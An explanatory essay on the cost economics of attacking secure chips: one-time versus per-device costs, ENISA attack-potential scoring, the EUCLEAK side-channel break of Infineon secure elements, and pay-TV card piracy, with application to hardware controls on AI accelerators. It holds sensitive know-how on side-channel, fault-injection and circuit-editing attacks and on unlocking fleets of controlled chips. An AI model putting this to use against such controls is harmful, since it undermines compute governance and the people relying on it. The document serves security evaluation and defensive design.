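# Finding a Chip Attack Once and Repeating It Across a Fleet

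## One-time and per-device costs of attacking a chip

A secure chip is a small computer that holds a secret its user cannot read. The secret is usually a cryptographic key, a long number the chip uses to decrypt data or sign messages. The chip does that arithmetic internally, so the key never has to leave it. Bank cards, phone SIM cards and pay-television smartcards work this way, as do the security processors in laptops and servers. Some printer makers put a similar chip in their toner cartridges to keep rival suppliers out. All of these chips depend on a property engineers call tamper resistance.

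Many secure chips also check the manufacturer's signature on a program before running it, which lets the manufacturer decide which games a console plays or which network a phone joins. Researchers have proposed the same kind of control for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, so that a chip would report its location or stop working without a valid licence. The likely attacker in these cases is the device's owner. Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn, computer scientists who broke smartcards in the 1990s, wrote in *Tamper Resistance* (1996) that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access. They pointed out that a bank keeps its PIN-checking module under observation in a computer room, but a pay-television pirate can take the card home and get several more to practise on.

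Attacking a chip has an identification cost, which is the one-time effort of finding an attack and showing that it works, and an exploitation cost, which is the effort of repeating the known attack on one more device. Laboratories that evaluate smartcards score both in points. Some chips are very expensive to break the first time, but each additional one is nearly free. This kind of attack is called break-once-run-anywhere. With other chips, the second costs almost as much to break as the first. For anyone protecting a fleet of thousands of devices of one type, the cost of repeating an attack usually matters more than the difficulty of the first break.

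### What carries over to the next chip

Attacks on chips fall into four broad families, which differ in how much of the first break an attacker can reuse.

In a software attack, the attacker sends input that the chip's own code mishandles, in order to take control or extract a key. Finding the flaw may take a skilled team a long time, but the same input then works on every chip that runs the same code until an update removes the flaw. *Tamper Resistance*, a later textbook chapter by Anderson with the same title, describes an example from 2019. Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune attacked a Gemalto hardware security module, a shielded computer in which banks and other firms keep keys. They sent malformed input to the emulator that came with the module's developer kit, found an overflow, and confirmed it on a real module. Despite the shielding, the code they then wrote installed firmware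 of their choosing and downloaded all the secrets.

Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the IBM 4758, the first commercial product to reach the top level of the US government's tamper-resistance standard. Between 2000 and 2005 they never found a way through the hardware, but they did find that the banking application most customers ran on it would reveal PINs and keys to a programmer who sent the right series of commands. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports a hardware-security expert's remark that the security community had broken every hardware security module it had obtained. That is one person's remark, and Anderson's account contradicts it if "broken" means getting through the physical shell. It is easier to believe if flaws in code and commands count too. Leading AI chips have less protection to begin with, since Nvidia's have no hardware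 security module, only a system processor with broader duties.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker passively records the power a chip draws, its electromagnetic emissions or the time it takes while it uses its key, and works out the key from the recordings. For each further chip, the attacker can reuse the analysis software and the knowledge of which signal leaks, but must get access to the chip, connect to it and measure again. The one-time work has become easier. Svenda (2025) writes in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis* that around 2000, independent researchers had powerful new side-channel ideas but no sample cards to try them on and no mature open-source tools. Between 2010 and 2017, they could get some smartcards in small quantities, and a community had grown up around open tools.

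Fault injection means disturbing a running chip so that it makes a mistake the attacker can use. Anderson and Kuhn described how a very brief irregularity in the supply voltage or clock signal can make a processor carry out a wrong instruction, for instance one that skips a password check. Nobody can predict which disturbance will produce which mistake, so the attacker has to search for one that works, and this search accounts for most of the identification cost. On the next chip, the attacker connects the equipment and starts from the setting that worked before. It will probably need some retuning, because the exact moment when a circuit is sensitive depends on the individual device, its voltage and its temperature.

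In an invasive attack, the attacker removes the chip's packaging and reads signals with fine needles or beams, or rewires the circuit with a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that cuts and deposits material at the scale of the chip's wiring. Anderson and Kuhn's prices are only of historical interest, since they date from 1996 and concern much coarser chips than today's. Anderson and Kuhn exposed a working smartcard processor with $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy. FIB machines cost several million dollars, but attackers on a low budget could rent time on one. A Cambridge laboratory took two weeks to reverse-engineer the Intel 80386, a mainstream PC processor, and usually needed about six specimens of a chip to get the design right. The attacker can keep the resulting map, but must open, cut and probe each new chip, and will destroy some of them in the process.

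| Kind of attack | What the attacker can reuse | What the attacker must redo on each further chip |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The flaw and the code that uses it | Deliver the code |
| Side channel | Knowledge of the leak, analysis software | Gain access, record, compute the key |
| Fault injection | Type and timing of the disturbance | Connect, retune, retry until the fault lands |
| Invasive circuit editing | Map of the circuit, plan of the cuts | Open the package, cut or probe, replace ruined chips |

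The last column assumes that every chip has its own key. If the manufacturer has stored the same key in all of them, a single extraction by any method opens the fleet, and even months of microscope work need to be done only once. Much the same happens when security depends on keeping the design secret. According to Anderson's textbook chapter, the reverse engineering of remote car keys led to class breaks, which affect every device of one design, and car theft rose notably as a result. The Mifare contactless card also suffered a class break, along with many building locks and transport ticketing systems. To avoid this, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes licensing circuits inside AI chips that store only a public key, so that there is no secret to extract. Where the design does need secrets, it recommends making each one unique.

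### The average cost per opened device

Let F be the identification cost, c the exploitation cost and N the number of devices that the attacker opens. The total bill is F + cN, so the average cost per device is

**F/N + c**

Suppose that F is $50 million and c is $5,000. These are round numbers for illustration and not estimates for any real chip.

| Devices opened (N) | Share of F per device | c | Average per device | Total bill |
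|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 | $55 million |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $100 million |
| 100,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 | $550 million |

The average cost per chip never falls below the $5,000 exploitation cost, however many chips the attacker opens. At a million chips it is $5,050, because the $50 million discovery cost adds only $50 per chip. The total exploitation cost equals the discovery cost when N = F/c, which is 10,000 chips here. Discovery is the larger part of the total below that number, and exploitation is the larger part above it.

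Money a chip designer spends on making the first break harder mostly protects against small operations. Doubling the one-time cost F from $50 million to $100 million adds $50,000 per chip for an attacker who wants 1,000 chips, which may well stop the project, but only $500 per chip for an attacker who wants 100,000. Doubling the per-device cost c from $5,000 to $10,000 adds $5,000 per chip at any scale. With F at $50 million, that raises the average for 100,000 chips from $5,500 to $10,500.

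The formula treats F and c as fixed, but both can change. An attacker may have to pay F more than once if the manufacturer can restore security after a break without replacing every device, a property called renewability. In the example, three updates that each force a new search of the same size would bring the cost of searches to $200 million and the total cost per chip to $25,000 at N = 10,000. Once someone publishes a full description of an attack, F is close to zero for later attackers, leaving only c. The per-chip cost c falls as technicians get practice and rises with every chip they ruin, and for modern accelerators the time per chip may matter as much as the money.

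### When an attack pays

A criminal profits only when the value v of one opened device is greater than the average cost, F/n + c. The profit from n devices is n(v − c) − F. If opening one of the chips in the example is worth $8,000, the attacker loses $20 million on 10,000 chips, breaks even at just under 16,700, and makes $250 million on 100,000. If it is worth $4,000, the attacker loses money on any number of chips.

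Payment-card relays, retail hacks and card sharing differ in which terms of this formula favour the attacker. In a relay, linked radio equipment connects a card in a victim's pocket to a payment terminal somewhere else, so that the victim pays for the thief's purchase. The equipment is cheap, which keeps F low, but somebody has to stand near every victim, and a single payment brings in little. A retail hack takes card details in bulk from a retailer's systems. The break-in is the expensive part, each further card costs almost nothing, and n can be enormous. Card sharing, which became an industry, uses one paid-up pay-television card to supply decryption codes over the internet to viewers who have no subscription. Radboud University's *Attacking smartcards* also rates pay television as probably the most interesting smartcard to attack. It notes that cloning a bank card is worthwhile only if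 the thief can do it quickly and without the owner noticing, which rules out attacks that take hours in a laboratory.

None of those cases requires opening a chip, but slow hardware attacks can also matter at scale, as the security tester Marc Witteman argued in his 2019 talk *When hardware attacks scale*. Software attacks get the attention because they need little equipment and are easy to repeat. But an attacker can use a hardware attack once, on one device, to extract its software, and reading that software may reveal a flaw that can be exploited on every device without hardware. The laboratory work then counts toward the one-time cost F, however slow it was, and the per-device cost c is the cost of sending a message.

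The car keys and the Mifare card fit this pattern reasonably well, although in those cases reverse engineering a device's design exposed the rest. The argument holds only if there is a repeatable flaw to find. Extracting code that is already public gains the attacker nothing, and if the code has no usable flaw, the attacker must physically attack the next chip too. A hardware attack is also not always necessary. In the Gemalto case, an emulator from the manufacturer was enough. Designers should take from Witteman that the cost of a physical attack is a poor guide to the cost of repeating its result.

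### Three economic models

Economists of computer security have worked on the same problem, mostly with burglars and spammers in mind. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, took a computer system that many organisations install and a thief who knows one unreported flaw in it. Their serial thief robs one victim after another. Each theft brings in the expected loot less the expected punishment; call the difference m. Each theft also carries a probability d that the defenders will notice the method and repair the flaw, which ends the spree. The flaw is therefore worth

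m + (1 − d)m + (1 − d)²m + … = m/d

If defenders double d, the chance that each use exposes the flaw, they halve the flaw's value, even if the police never catch anybody. Theft stops paying when m/d is less than the cost of finding the flaw. For chips, m becomes v − c, and 1/d replaces N because it is the number of devices the attacker can expect to open before defenders shut the method down. If F is $50 million and the margin is $3,000 per chip, the attack pays only if fewer than one use in about 16,700 exposes the flaw.

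This reasoning depends on victims wanting the repair, but an owner who has just unlocked a chip will refuse the patch. No patch can fix a flaw in the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs, because it is permanently set at the factory. Schechter and Smith admitted that slow patching weakened their conclusion even for ordinary software. When the attacker is the owner, discovery matters only if it has some other consequence, such as the manufacturer refusing to recognise the chip's key (revocation) or ending deliveries.

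Schechter and Smith also modelled a parallel thief, who automates the attack and hits many targets before a patch can go out. One slip may lose the whole haul, so the thief adds targets only until the extra risk outweighs the extra loot. If every target holds the same loot and adds the same risk r of losing everything, the best number of targets is about 1/(2r). For a risk of one in a thousand, that is 500 targets, with only an even chance of getting away with it. Even a small risk per device therefore limits the size of the operation. This model seems to fit a secret programme to unlock controlled chips, where one unlocked chip in the wrong hands could expose all the others. Schechter and Smith warned that identical defences keep r low, because a method that gets past one copy gets past the next, and they recommended varying them.

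In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims less than doubles the cost. One spam campaign he cites sent 350 million messages and earned $2,800. An attacker who spends one hour of minimum-wage effort on each victim could reach 386 people for the same money. To compete with the spammer, the targeted attacker needs victims worth far more than average and a way to identify them. Herley thinks this is why most people never face a targeted attack, even if they are careless with their passwords.

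His later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, defines scalable attacks more strictly, requiring the cost to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. Any attack with a fixed cost per victim eventually fails this test. His examples include physical side-channel attacks, because getting close to a million users costs far more than getting close to one. An attack that costs F + cN passes when N is small and fails when N is large. With the figures above, going from 1,000 chips to 2,000 raises the total cost by 9%, going from 10,000 to 20,000 raises it by 50%, and going from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it by 91%. So the attack is scalable for the first few thousand chips and stops being scalable somewhere past 10,000. Defenders can move that point. Herley's example is address space layout randomisation, which places a program's parts at unpredictable memory addresses on each machine,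 so an attack that worked on one machine may fail on the next. A per-chip key does something similar in hardware.

I would not take much comfort from Herley's main conclusion where the chips are expensive, however.

His thief has to find worthwhile victims, attack them, and turn the access into money, and most of the cost lies in the first and last steps. Someone attacking 10,000 identical accelerators that they own avoids both. They know where the chips are, each chip is worth about the same large amount, and the computing power is what they want. Only the cost of the attack remains, so an effort per chip that would be absurd against an email account may be reasonable.

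The third model comes from a paper on copy protection by four Microsoft employees, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Protection* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2003). They assumed that somebody would break individual players whatever the design, and considered what would follow. A system is weak against "break once, break everywhere" if a break on one player also works on any other player of its class, and strong if what the attacker learned from one player is no use on another. Their example of a weak system was the scrambling on DVDs, since the program that defeated it spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts.

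Making attackers break each player separately does little to protect films, because one broken player releases the film and people then copy it from one another. Breaking one accelerator does not unlock others unless the attacker obtains a shared key or a reusable flaw, so the distinction that Biddle and colleagues drew between weak and strong systems matters more for hardware controls than for the copy protection they were writing about. But the distinction is too coarse, because their strong system requires that nothing carries over from one break to the next. With chips something nearly always does, even if only the circuit map and a technician's experience. The exploitation cost measures the work that remains for each additional chip.

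### How a state differs from a criminal

Schechter and Smith's thief and Herley's spammer both stop when the attack loses money. Herley limits his argument to attackers who want a profit and leaves other attackers as a question for research. A state that wants to unlock a fleet of accelerators is not after profit, and it differs from a criminal in at least three ways that change the calculation of costs and benefits.

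For a criminal, v is what a buyer will pay for stolen or unlocked goods. A state can use the chips itself, so v is what the computing power is worth to it, which may be far above any black-market price. That value is still limited, because a state that can smuggle in unrestricted chips, rent computing power abroad or make its own accelerators has no reason to spend more on unlocking than the cheapest of these would cost.

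It can also accept losses, ruining chips or running the programme at a loss for years. No court is likely to fine it, so the punishment term in Schechter and Smith's formula is close to zero. The most similar attacker in their paper is the terrorist, who spreads the cost of a flaw over many victims, gains from an attack even without stealing anything, and has little to lose if caught.

The pirates Anderson and Kuhn described rented time on FIB machines, which added the rent to the cost of every card. A state that buys the machines and employs the operators moves most of that spending into the one-time cost F, and the per-device cost c shrinks to labour, machine hours and ruined chips. The number of machines still limits how many chips come out each month. Owning the equipment sets states apart less than it used to, according to Anderson's textbook chapter. In 1991 IBM's engineers sorted attackers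 into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, but outsiders now rent the best equipment, and university teams and commercial competitors can do what once took a national laboratory. A state's advantage lies more in how many machines and people it can keep at work, and for how long.

Designers of controls for AI chips have begun to account for these differences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* takes as its main adversary a clandestine non-state project with about $1 billion that is trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and treats a state that attacks its chips openly as the "ambitious" case. For 10,000 chips, that budget allows $100,000 per chip. If the one-time cost F is $50 million, the per-chip cost c must exceed $95,000 to put the attack over budget. If c is only $5,000, F must exceed $950 million. Either would be hard to achieve for a chip that its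 owner can keep in a laboratory indefinitely.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets a more modest goal. For ordinary attackers, getting round the control should cost more than complying with it. For states with their own failure-analysis laboratories, an attack need only leave evidence that inspectors can find later, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. In Schechter and Smith's terms, the approach to states relies on d, the chance of discovery, rather than on the attack costs F and c. That could work on a state that has signed an agreement and wants to appear to keep it. A state that unlocks its chips openly has already accepted discovery, so only the cost of the attack could stop it.

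## How smartcard evaluators score the two costs

Companies that make chips for payment cards and passports have an accredited outside laboratory attack a new design before banks and governments rely on it. The testing follows Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The maker first states what the chip should protect, and after the tests a certification body decides whether to issue a certificate. For each attack that works, the laboratory adds up points for the effort it took. The total is called the attack potential, and the attack with the lowest total decides the result. To pass AVA_VAN.5, the highest of the five levels of vulnerability testing, a smartcard chip must have no known attack that scores below 31.

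In the EU, evaluators take the points from ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapted the method from an earlier one by SOG-IS, a group of European certification bodies. The second version applies from 16 December 2025, according to the document's web listing (ENISA, 2024). BSI (2026), Germany's federal office for information security, has certified an Infineon chip under the scheme at AVA_VAN.5.

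### Why the smartcard method has two phases

The general Common Criteria methodology gives each attack a single score that covers both finding it and repeating it. This is probably because the methodology has to cover every kind of product, including ordinary software, where running the finished attack program is enough to repeat the attack.

According to ENISA, card issuers and others who manage risk on the basis of a certificate need to know both what it costs to demonstrate an attack and what it costs to carry out once a script for it is on the internet.

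Evaluators rate an identification phase and an exploitation phase. The identification score includes the work of building any equipment. If an experiment gives only a partial result, such as a few bytes of a key, the evaluators must explain how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by trying every remaining possibility on a computer. The identification phase ends with a script that describes the attack step by step.

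For the exploitation phase, ENISA assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack on another chip using the script. For a fault attack, the script would give the right moment and the right spot on the chip, so the second attacker skips the long search. The script can also lower the skill required, since the second attacker may only need to measure a time interval where the first had to reverse-engineer the software from power recordings. Evaluators often estimate this phase without carrying it out, and the chip maker can challenge their figures before the certification body decides.

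Identification scores also fall as an attack technique ages. When a laboratory develops a new kind of attack, the development time counts towards the score at first. Once the certification bodies decide that the technique is established, that time no longer counts.

### Points and bands

Six factors go into the score. The table lists the levels of each factor from easiest to hardest, with the points in the same order.

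| Factor | Levels | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under an hour, under a day, under a week, under a month, over a month, over four months | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | layman, proficient, expert, experts in several fields | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | public, restricted, sensitive, critical, critical+ | 0, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, not practical |
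| Chips needed | under 10, under 30, under 100, over 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Equipment | none, standard, specialised, bespoke, several bespoke | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Special test samples | public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 5, 9 | not scored |

Time scores more points in exploitation than in identification. Between a week and a month of work scores 3 points if it went into finding the attack and 6 if every repetition needs it. To that extent, the scoring favours chips that are slow to break a second time.

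The highest step, over four months, is an exception that evaluators have to justify with measurements. They will rarely spend more than three months attacking one chip, and ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, so they extrapolate to estimate longer times.

The expertise rating distinguishes a proficient attacker, who can follow written procedures and adjust settings as a manual describes, from an expert, who can devise attacks or adapt them to a new target. Operating some machines, such as a FIB, counts as expert work even when the attack is simple and well documented.

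Knowledge of the design ranges from what anyone can download to "critical+" information, which only a few people at the chip maker know. Attackers normally need inside knowledge only once, because they put what they learn into the script.

Evaluators rate equipment mainly by purchase price. A tool is standard up to €10,000, specialised between €10,000 and €200,000, and bespoke above €200,000. These prices are for buying the machine, not for carrying out the attack, so a rented FIB may move down a class.

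Special test samples are chips that the maker prepares for the laboratory, for instance with protections switched off or with a key the evaluators already know. They save months of work. The points for a sample reflect how hard it would be for a criminal to get one. The evaluators rate the attack with and without the samples and normally take the lower total.

The sum of both phases falls into one of five bands:

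| Strongest attacker the chip resists | Points |
|---|---|
| High | 31 or more |
| Moderate | 25 to 30 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21 to 24 |
| Basic | 16 to 20 |
| No rating | 15 or fewer |

A chip rated Moderate fails AVA_VAN.5. The rating describes the attacker a chip can resist, so a chip rated Basic stops only people with little skill and equipment.

### A cipher key worked through

In *Who tells you that your secure product is actually secure?* (2015), Hugues Thiebeauld, who runs the security testing company eShard, gave an example to a workshop of risk managers and engineers. An attacker uses statistical analysis of a side channel to extract a complete key for AES, a standard cipher, from a secure element, which is a small chip built to store keys and resist physical attack.

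| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | under a month: 3 | under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | critical: 6 | public: 0 |
| Chips needed | under 10: 0 | under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The two phases add up to 26 points, which is Moderate, and the product fails because it needs 31. The points for these levels are the same in the 2025 tables as in the 2015 ones. The largest item is critical design knowledge, at 6 points. It adds nothing in the second phase because the script already contains what the first attacker learned from the secret documents.

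Now suppose the key is a master key, identical in every card. Under ENISA's general rule, evaluators may give no exploitation points when the identification phase has already revealed a secret common to all the chips, since the key is then written in the script. The total drops from 26 to 17, and the rating from Moderate to Basic, although the laboratory work is the same.

To reach High, a chip with a master key has to earn all 31 points from identification alone. The most an attack can score for identification is 32, apart from special samples and extra points for removing a difficult package. That score requires more than four months, experts in several fields, critical+ knowledge, more than 100 chips and several bespoke machines. A master-key design could therefore reach High only if finding the key took nearly the maximum effort on every factor, or if the evaluators judged some step impracticable.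 Few real designs would reach it, which is presumably what the people who set the rule intended.

### Attacks too slow to matter

An asterisk in ENISA's full tables means "not practical", and a single one gives the chip a High rating regardless of the other points. Under Common Criteria, an attack is not practical if nobody can carry it out in time to be useful to the attacker. How soon that is depends on what the key unlocks, so ENISA gives two examples.

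In the first example, the card belongs to an online system and holds only its own keys. The operator deactivates those keys within days of a report that the card is lost, so even an attack that extracts them in a week isn't practical. In the second example, the card holds system-wide keys, and fraud remains possible after the operator has blocked that card. An attack on it may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Where evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, about how long a generation of cards stays in circulation.

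The individual keys help in the first example only because the victim reports the loss and the operator acts on it. If either step is missing, the same one-week attack becomes practical again. Someone who attacks their own pay-television card or AI accelerator at home has no loss to report, so the operator would have to notice the break in some other way, such as the same key appearing in two places.

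ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) covers larger products such as payment terminals, hardware security modules and smart meters. Evaluators rate the same two phases, identification and exploitation, but add a factor for the attacker's window of opportunity. Access with no risk of detection scores 0, and access that has to last a week or more scores 4 for identification and 5 for exploitation. An attack that takes two weeks is impossible if the key changes every week. An owner working in a private laboratory would always score 0 on this factor.

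On these other tables, Thiebeauld's attack would get 15 points for identification and 11 for exploitation, assuming one working device in each phase, unlimited access and the highest available category of design knowledge. The total is still 26 and the rating still Moderate, but exploitation accounts for more of the total because evaluators of security boxes give 4 points for needing even one working device, while smartcard evaluators give none for fewer than ten.

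### What the sum hides

Adding the scores for the two phases makes practical sense because certification needs a single total to compare with a pass mark, and before a script is public, an attacker must complete both phases. But two attacks with the same total can differ greatly in how hard they are to repeat across a fleet. Each of the attacks below scores 26. The second is Thiebeauld's, and the first and third are invented to fit the tables.

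| Attack | Identification | Exploitation | Machine time for 10,000 more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of reverse engineering reveal a master key | 26 | 0 | None |
| Side-channel recording of each chip's own key | 17 | 9 | 10,000 hours to 10,000 days |
| Circuit editing of each chip with a FIB | 12 | 14 | 10,000 days to 10,000 weeks |

With ten sets of equipment running day and night, the side-channel attacker needs between six weeks and almost three years for the 10,000 chips, and the FIB operator needs between almost three years and nineteen years. The attacker who holds the master key needs no further time. All three chips would carry the same Moderate rating, so a buyer who sees only the rating cannot tell which chip suits the fleet.

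The ranges are wide because the time bands are wide. An attack that takes 59 minutes per chip and one that takes a second both score 0 for time. Over 10,000 chips, the first would take more than a year of continuous work and the second less than three hours.

There is also no factor for how many devices the attacker opens after the first. Fleet size matters only as a limit on how many chips the attacker can use up. If the maker builds n chips, identification counts as not practical when it takes 2,000 samples or n/(1 + (log n)²), whichever is lower. For exploitation the limit is 500 or n/(1 + (log n)³), whichever is lower. The limits are 1,025 and 248 for a production run of 20,000 chips, and 588 and 153 for a run of 10,000. They reflect how many samples an attacker could plausibly obtain for one attack, so a small production run counts in the chip's favour and a large one has no effect.

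The exploitation score also differs from c in the formula F + cN, which is the cost of attacking one more device for an attacker who is already at work. ENISA assumes a new attacker, so the score includes that person's training and equipment. In Thiebeauld's example, 6 of the 9 points are for these entry costs, and only the 3 points for time recur with every card. In the FIB example, 10 of the 14 points are entry costs. A team that opens a thousand chips buys its machines once, or at most once per production line. The rows for time and for chips needed are the best guides to c in the tables.

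Even the row for chips can understate an attack's cost outside the smartcard trade. An attack that uses fewer than ten chips scores 0, which makes sense when a chip costs a few euros. With accelerators worth $30,000 each, an attack that ruined eight chips for each one opened would still score 0, although the ruined chips would add $240,000 to the cost of every success.

Once Thiebeauld's script is freely available, the next attacker's work scores only the 9 exploitation points, which alone would fall in the lowest band, "No rating". ENISA's evaluators still include the 17 identification points in the total. They also assume that whoever finds the attack shares it completely. A footnote in ENISA's document calls this a worst-case assumption that isn't always correct, particularly when the motive is profit and rival criminal organisations would have to share with one another. Makers of phone-unlocking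 tools, for example, sell the tool and keep the method to themselves. Inside a state programme, the assumption is close to ordinary practice because the team that finds the attack and the technicians who repeat it work for the same employer.

### EUCLEAK: a score checked against a real attack

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes an attack on secure elements from Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips. Roche, who works at the security company NinjaLab, mainly targeted the YubiKey 5 Series, tokens that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in. The token holds a private key and uses the ECDSA signature scheme to sign a challenge from the website.

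For each signature, an ECDSA chip draws a fresh random number k and uses it once. Write h for the hash of the message, r and s for the two parts of the signature and N for a public constant. Anyone who learns k can then compute the private key d from

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

A single leaked k is enough to recover the private key. To sign, the chip must invert k, and in Infineon's code the time this took depended on the number being inverted. Roche could see the variation in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had disguised k by multiplying it by a random mask, but the mask was too short to prevent the attack. Infineon's fix makes the mask as long as k.

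Finding all this took two years, with long pauses. Roche did the first reverse engineering early in 2022, tried an attack that failed in spring 2023, and closed the project that summer. He resumed work early in 2024 and recovered a YubiKey's private key on 5 April. Because a YubiKey never outputs its private keys, he had learned the signals on a Feitian card, which contained a similar Infineon chip and let him load keys he chose. The card was cheap and openly for sale. His equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. The oscilloscope he used for the YubiKey recordings added about €30,000, though he was confident the cheaper one would have worked.

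Nobody has published an official rating, but the tables allow a rough one.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 | Over a month to find, under a day to repeat |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | An expert finds it, a proficient person follows the script |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | Public information only |
| Chips needed | 0 | 0 | Fewer than 10 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | Specialised |
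| Special test samples | 0 | – | The Feitian card was on public sale |
| Total | 13 | 9 | |

The total of 22 is Enhanced-Basic, nine points short of a pass at AVA_VAN.5, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If every tool cost less than €10,000, an evaluator might call the equipment standard, and the total would fall to 18, which is Basic. An evaluator could also raise the total by giving 6 points for more than four months of work, 7 for experts in several fields, and 2 because nobody outside knew that the Feitian card could stand in for a YubiKey. If the repetition then took several days and an expert, the total would be 18 + 12 = 30, which still fails. It reaches 32 and passes only if the second attacker also needs experts in several fields, which the script is supposed to make unnecessary.

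Swissbit, which also makes login tokens with the Infineon chip, comes closer to that hard reading. According to its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), the attack requires specialised equipment and advanced expertise in electrical and cryptographic engineering. For some credentials, the attacker also needs specific information, such as an identifier or a PIN. Swissbit had an interest in defending its product, but it does seem optimistic to assume that a proficient technician with a manual could carry out the attack as Roche published it.

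His timings for the repeat are better supported than the skill levels. Recording 200 signatures from the YubiKey took about five minutes. He estimated that the physical phase, including opening and closing the case, would take less than an hour, although he never found a reliable way to repackage the token. The analysis took about 24 hours, nearly all of it spent matching signals by hand. The total is roughly 25 hours, just over the limit for the "under a day" band. Evaluators of security boxes count a day as eight working hours, so by their measure the repeat takes several days and earns 4 points instead of 3.

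Roche thought that proper engineering would bring the analysis under an hour. The whole repetition would then take less than two hours and score 3 points for time. Reducing the time from 25 hours to two therefore changes the score by one point at most. For someone copying one key from each of 10,000 tokens, the same reduction would cut the work from 250,000 hours to 20,000, or from about 140 person-years to 11. The time score for finding the attack also rises slowly, from 5 points for five weeks of searching to 6 for two years.

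A YubiKey makes a separate key for each website, and the attacker must record and analyse each key separately, though the case needs opening only once. EUCLEAK is a class break but far from a break-once-run-anywhere attack, because the attacker needs each token in hand. Revocation also works less well than in ENISA's first example, because if the thief returns the token unnoticed, the owner has no reason to report it. The copy then works until the owner cancels the credential, unless the website checks the counter that some tokens send and notices inconsistent values.

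#### Two weeks with a home-made probe

Late in 2024, the security consultancy NCC Group was asked to duplicate the attack, which gives a rare look at what a second team needs. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the team had two weeks, too little time to obtain the commercial probes that Roche had used. It made its own by soldering a wire loop half a millimetre across to the end of a thin cable, under a microscope, and shielding it with copper tube from an old thermocouple. The team also had to simulate the finger touch that the token requires before signing, and to work around a fault in the oscilloscope. Some of its amplifiers did not work together, and it never found out why.

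The team captured the emissions and could make out the features that leak the key. It never recovered a private key, because the recordings were not quite sharp enough and time ran out before the long analysis. NCC Group's web summary, *Adventures in EM Side Channel Attacks*, describes a successful replication of the attack, but the team replicated only the signal capture.

Two weeks of expert work with specialised equipment scores at least 14 points as an exploitation phase, compared with 9 in the estimate above. Much of the delay came from improvised equipment, and a team with Roche's probe might have reached the key. But the result also shows how much work ENISA's word "script" covers. Even with Roche's long and detailed report, a competent team still had to build a measuring station, find the signal and prepare the analysis. Learning an attack from its description is a third kind of effort,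 between discovery and routine repetition, and each new team has to do it once. It took far less effort than discovery here, and it matters most to an attacker with only a handful of devices to open, who can't spread the effort over many.

#### What the certificates had missed

According to Roche, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the two highest levels. NinjaLab says it affects every Infineon security microcontroller with the company's cryptographic library, including its TPMs, the chips that help computers check their software at start-up. Evaluators can score only the attacks they know of, and a laboratory with about three person-months for a new chip is unlikely to repeat a search like Roche's, which he gave up once before it succeeded. A High rating is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a chip would resist a state prepared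 to keep a team on it for years, since the certificate records only that a short, competent search found no easier attack. Thiebeauld had warned the risk managers in 2015 that a certificate is valid only on the day of issue.

heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that, after the disclosure, the German authorities had to certify some products again because they met the criteria only with updated software. Yubico had already moved new YubiKeys to its own cryptographic library in May 2024, but it cannot update the firmware of tokens it has already sold. Roche expected that most other products with the flawed library could not be updated either. Products that cannot be updated will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

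## Pay-television smartcards

Pay-television companies planned from the start to replace their chips. They kept the secrets in a smartcard that slides into the receiver, so if attackers broke the card, they could post every subscriber a new one without replacing the expensive receiver. *Method and apparatus for preventing piracy of digital content*, a US patent, gives this as the reason for using cards, and adds that attackers broke them so regularly that operators repeatedly had to pay for replacements. Court files and the trade press recorded many of the prices and quantities, so both sides' costs are partly known.

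### How a card unscrambled the picture

Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* describes in detail VideoCrypt, the system used by the British satellite broadcaster BSkyB. VideoCrypt cut every line of the picture at some point and swapped the two pieces. The cutting points kept changing, and a decoder needed the right 60-bit number, called the control word, to work them out. Every 2.5 seconds BSkyB sent a 32-byte message in a part of the signal that carries no picture. The decoder passed the message to the card, which ran it through a secret function to produce the next control word.

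All cards tuned to the same channel gave the same answer, so the function was a secret shared across the fleet. Anyone who extracted it from one card could program it into another processor and sell the result as a pirate card.

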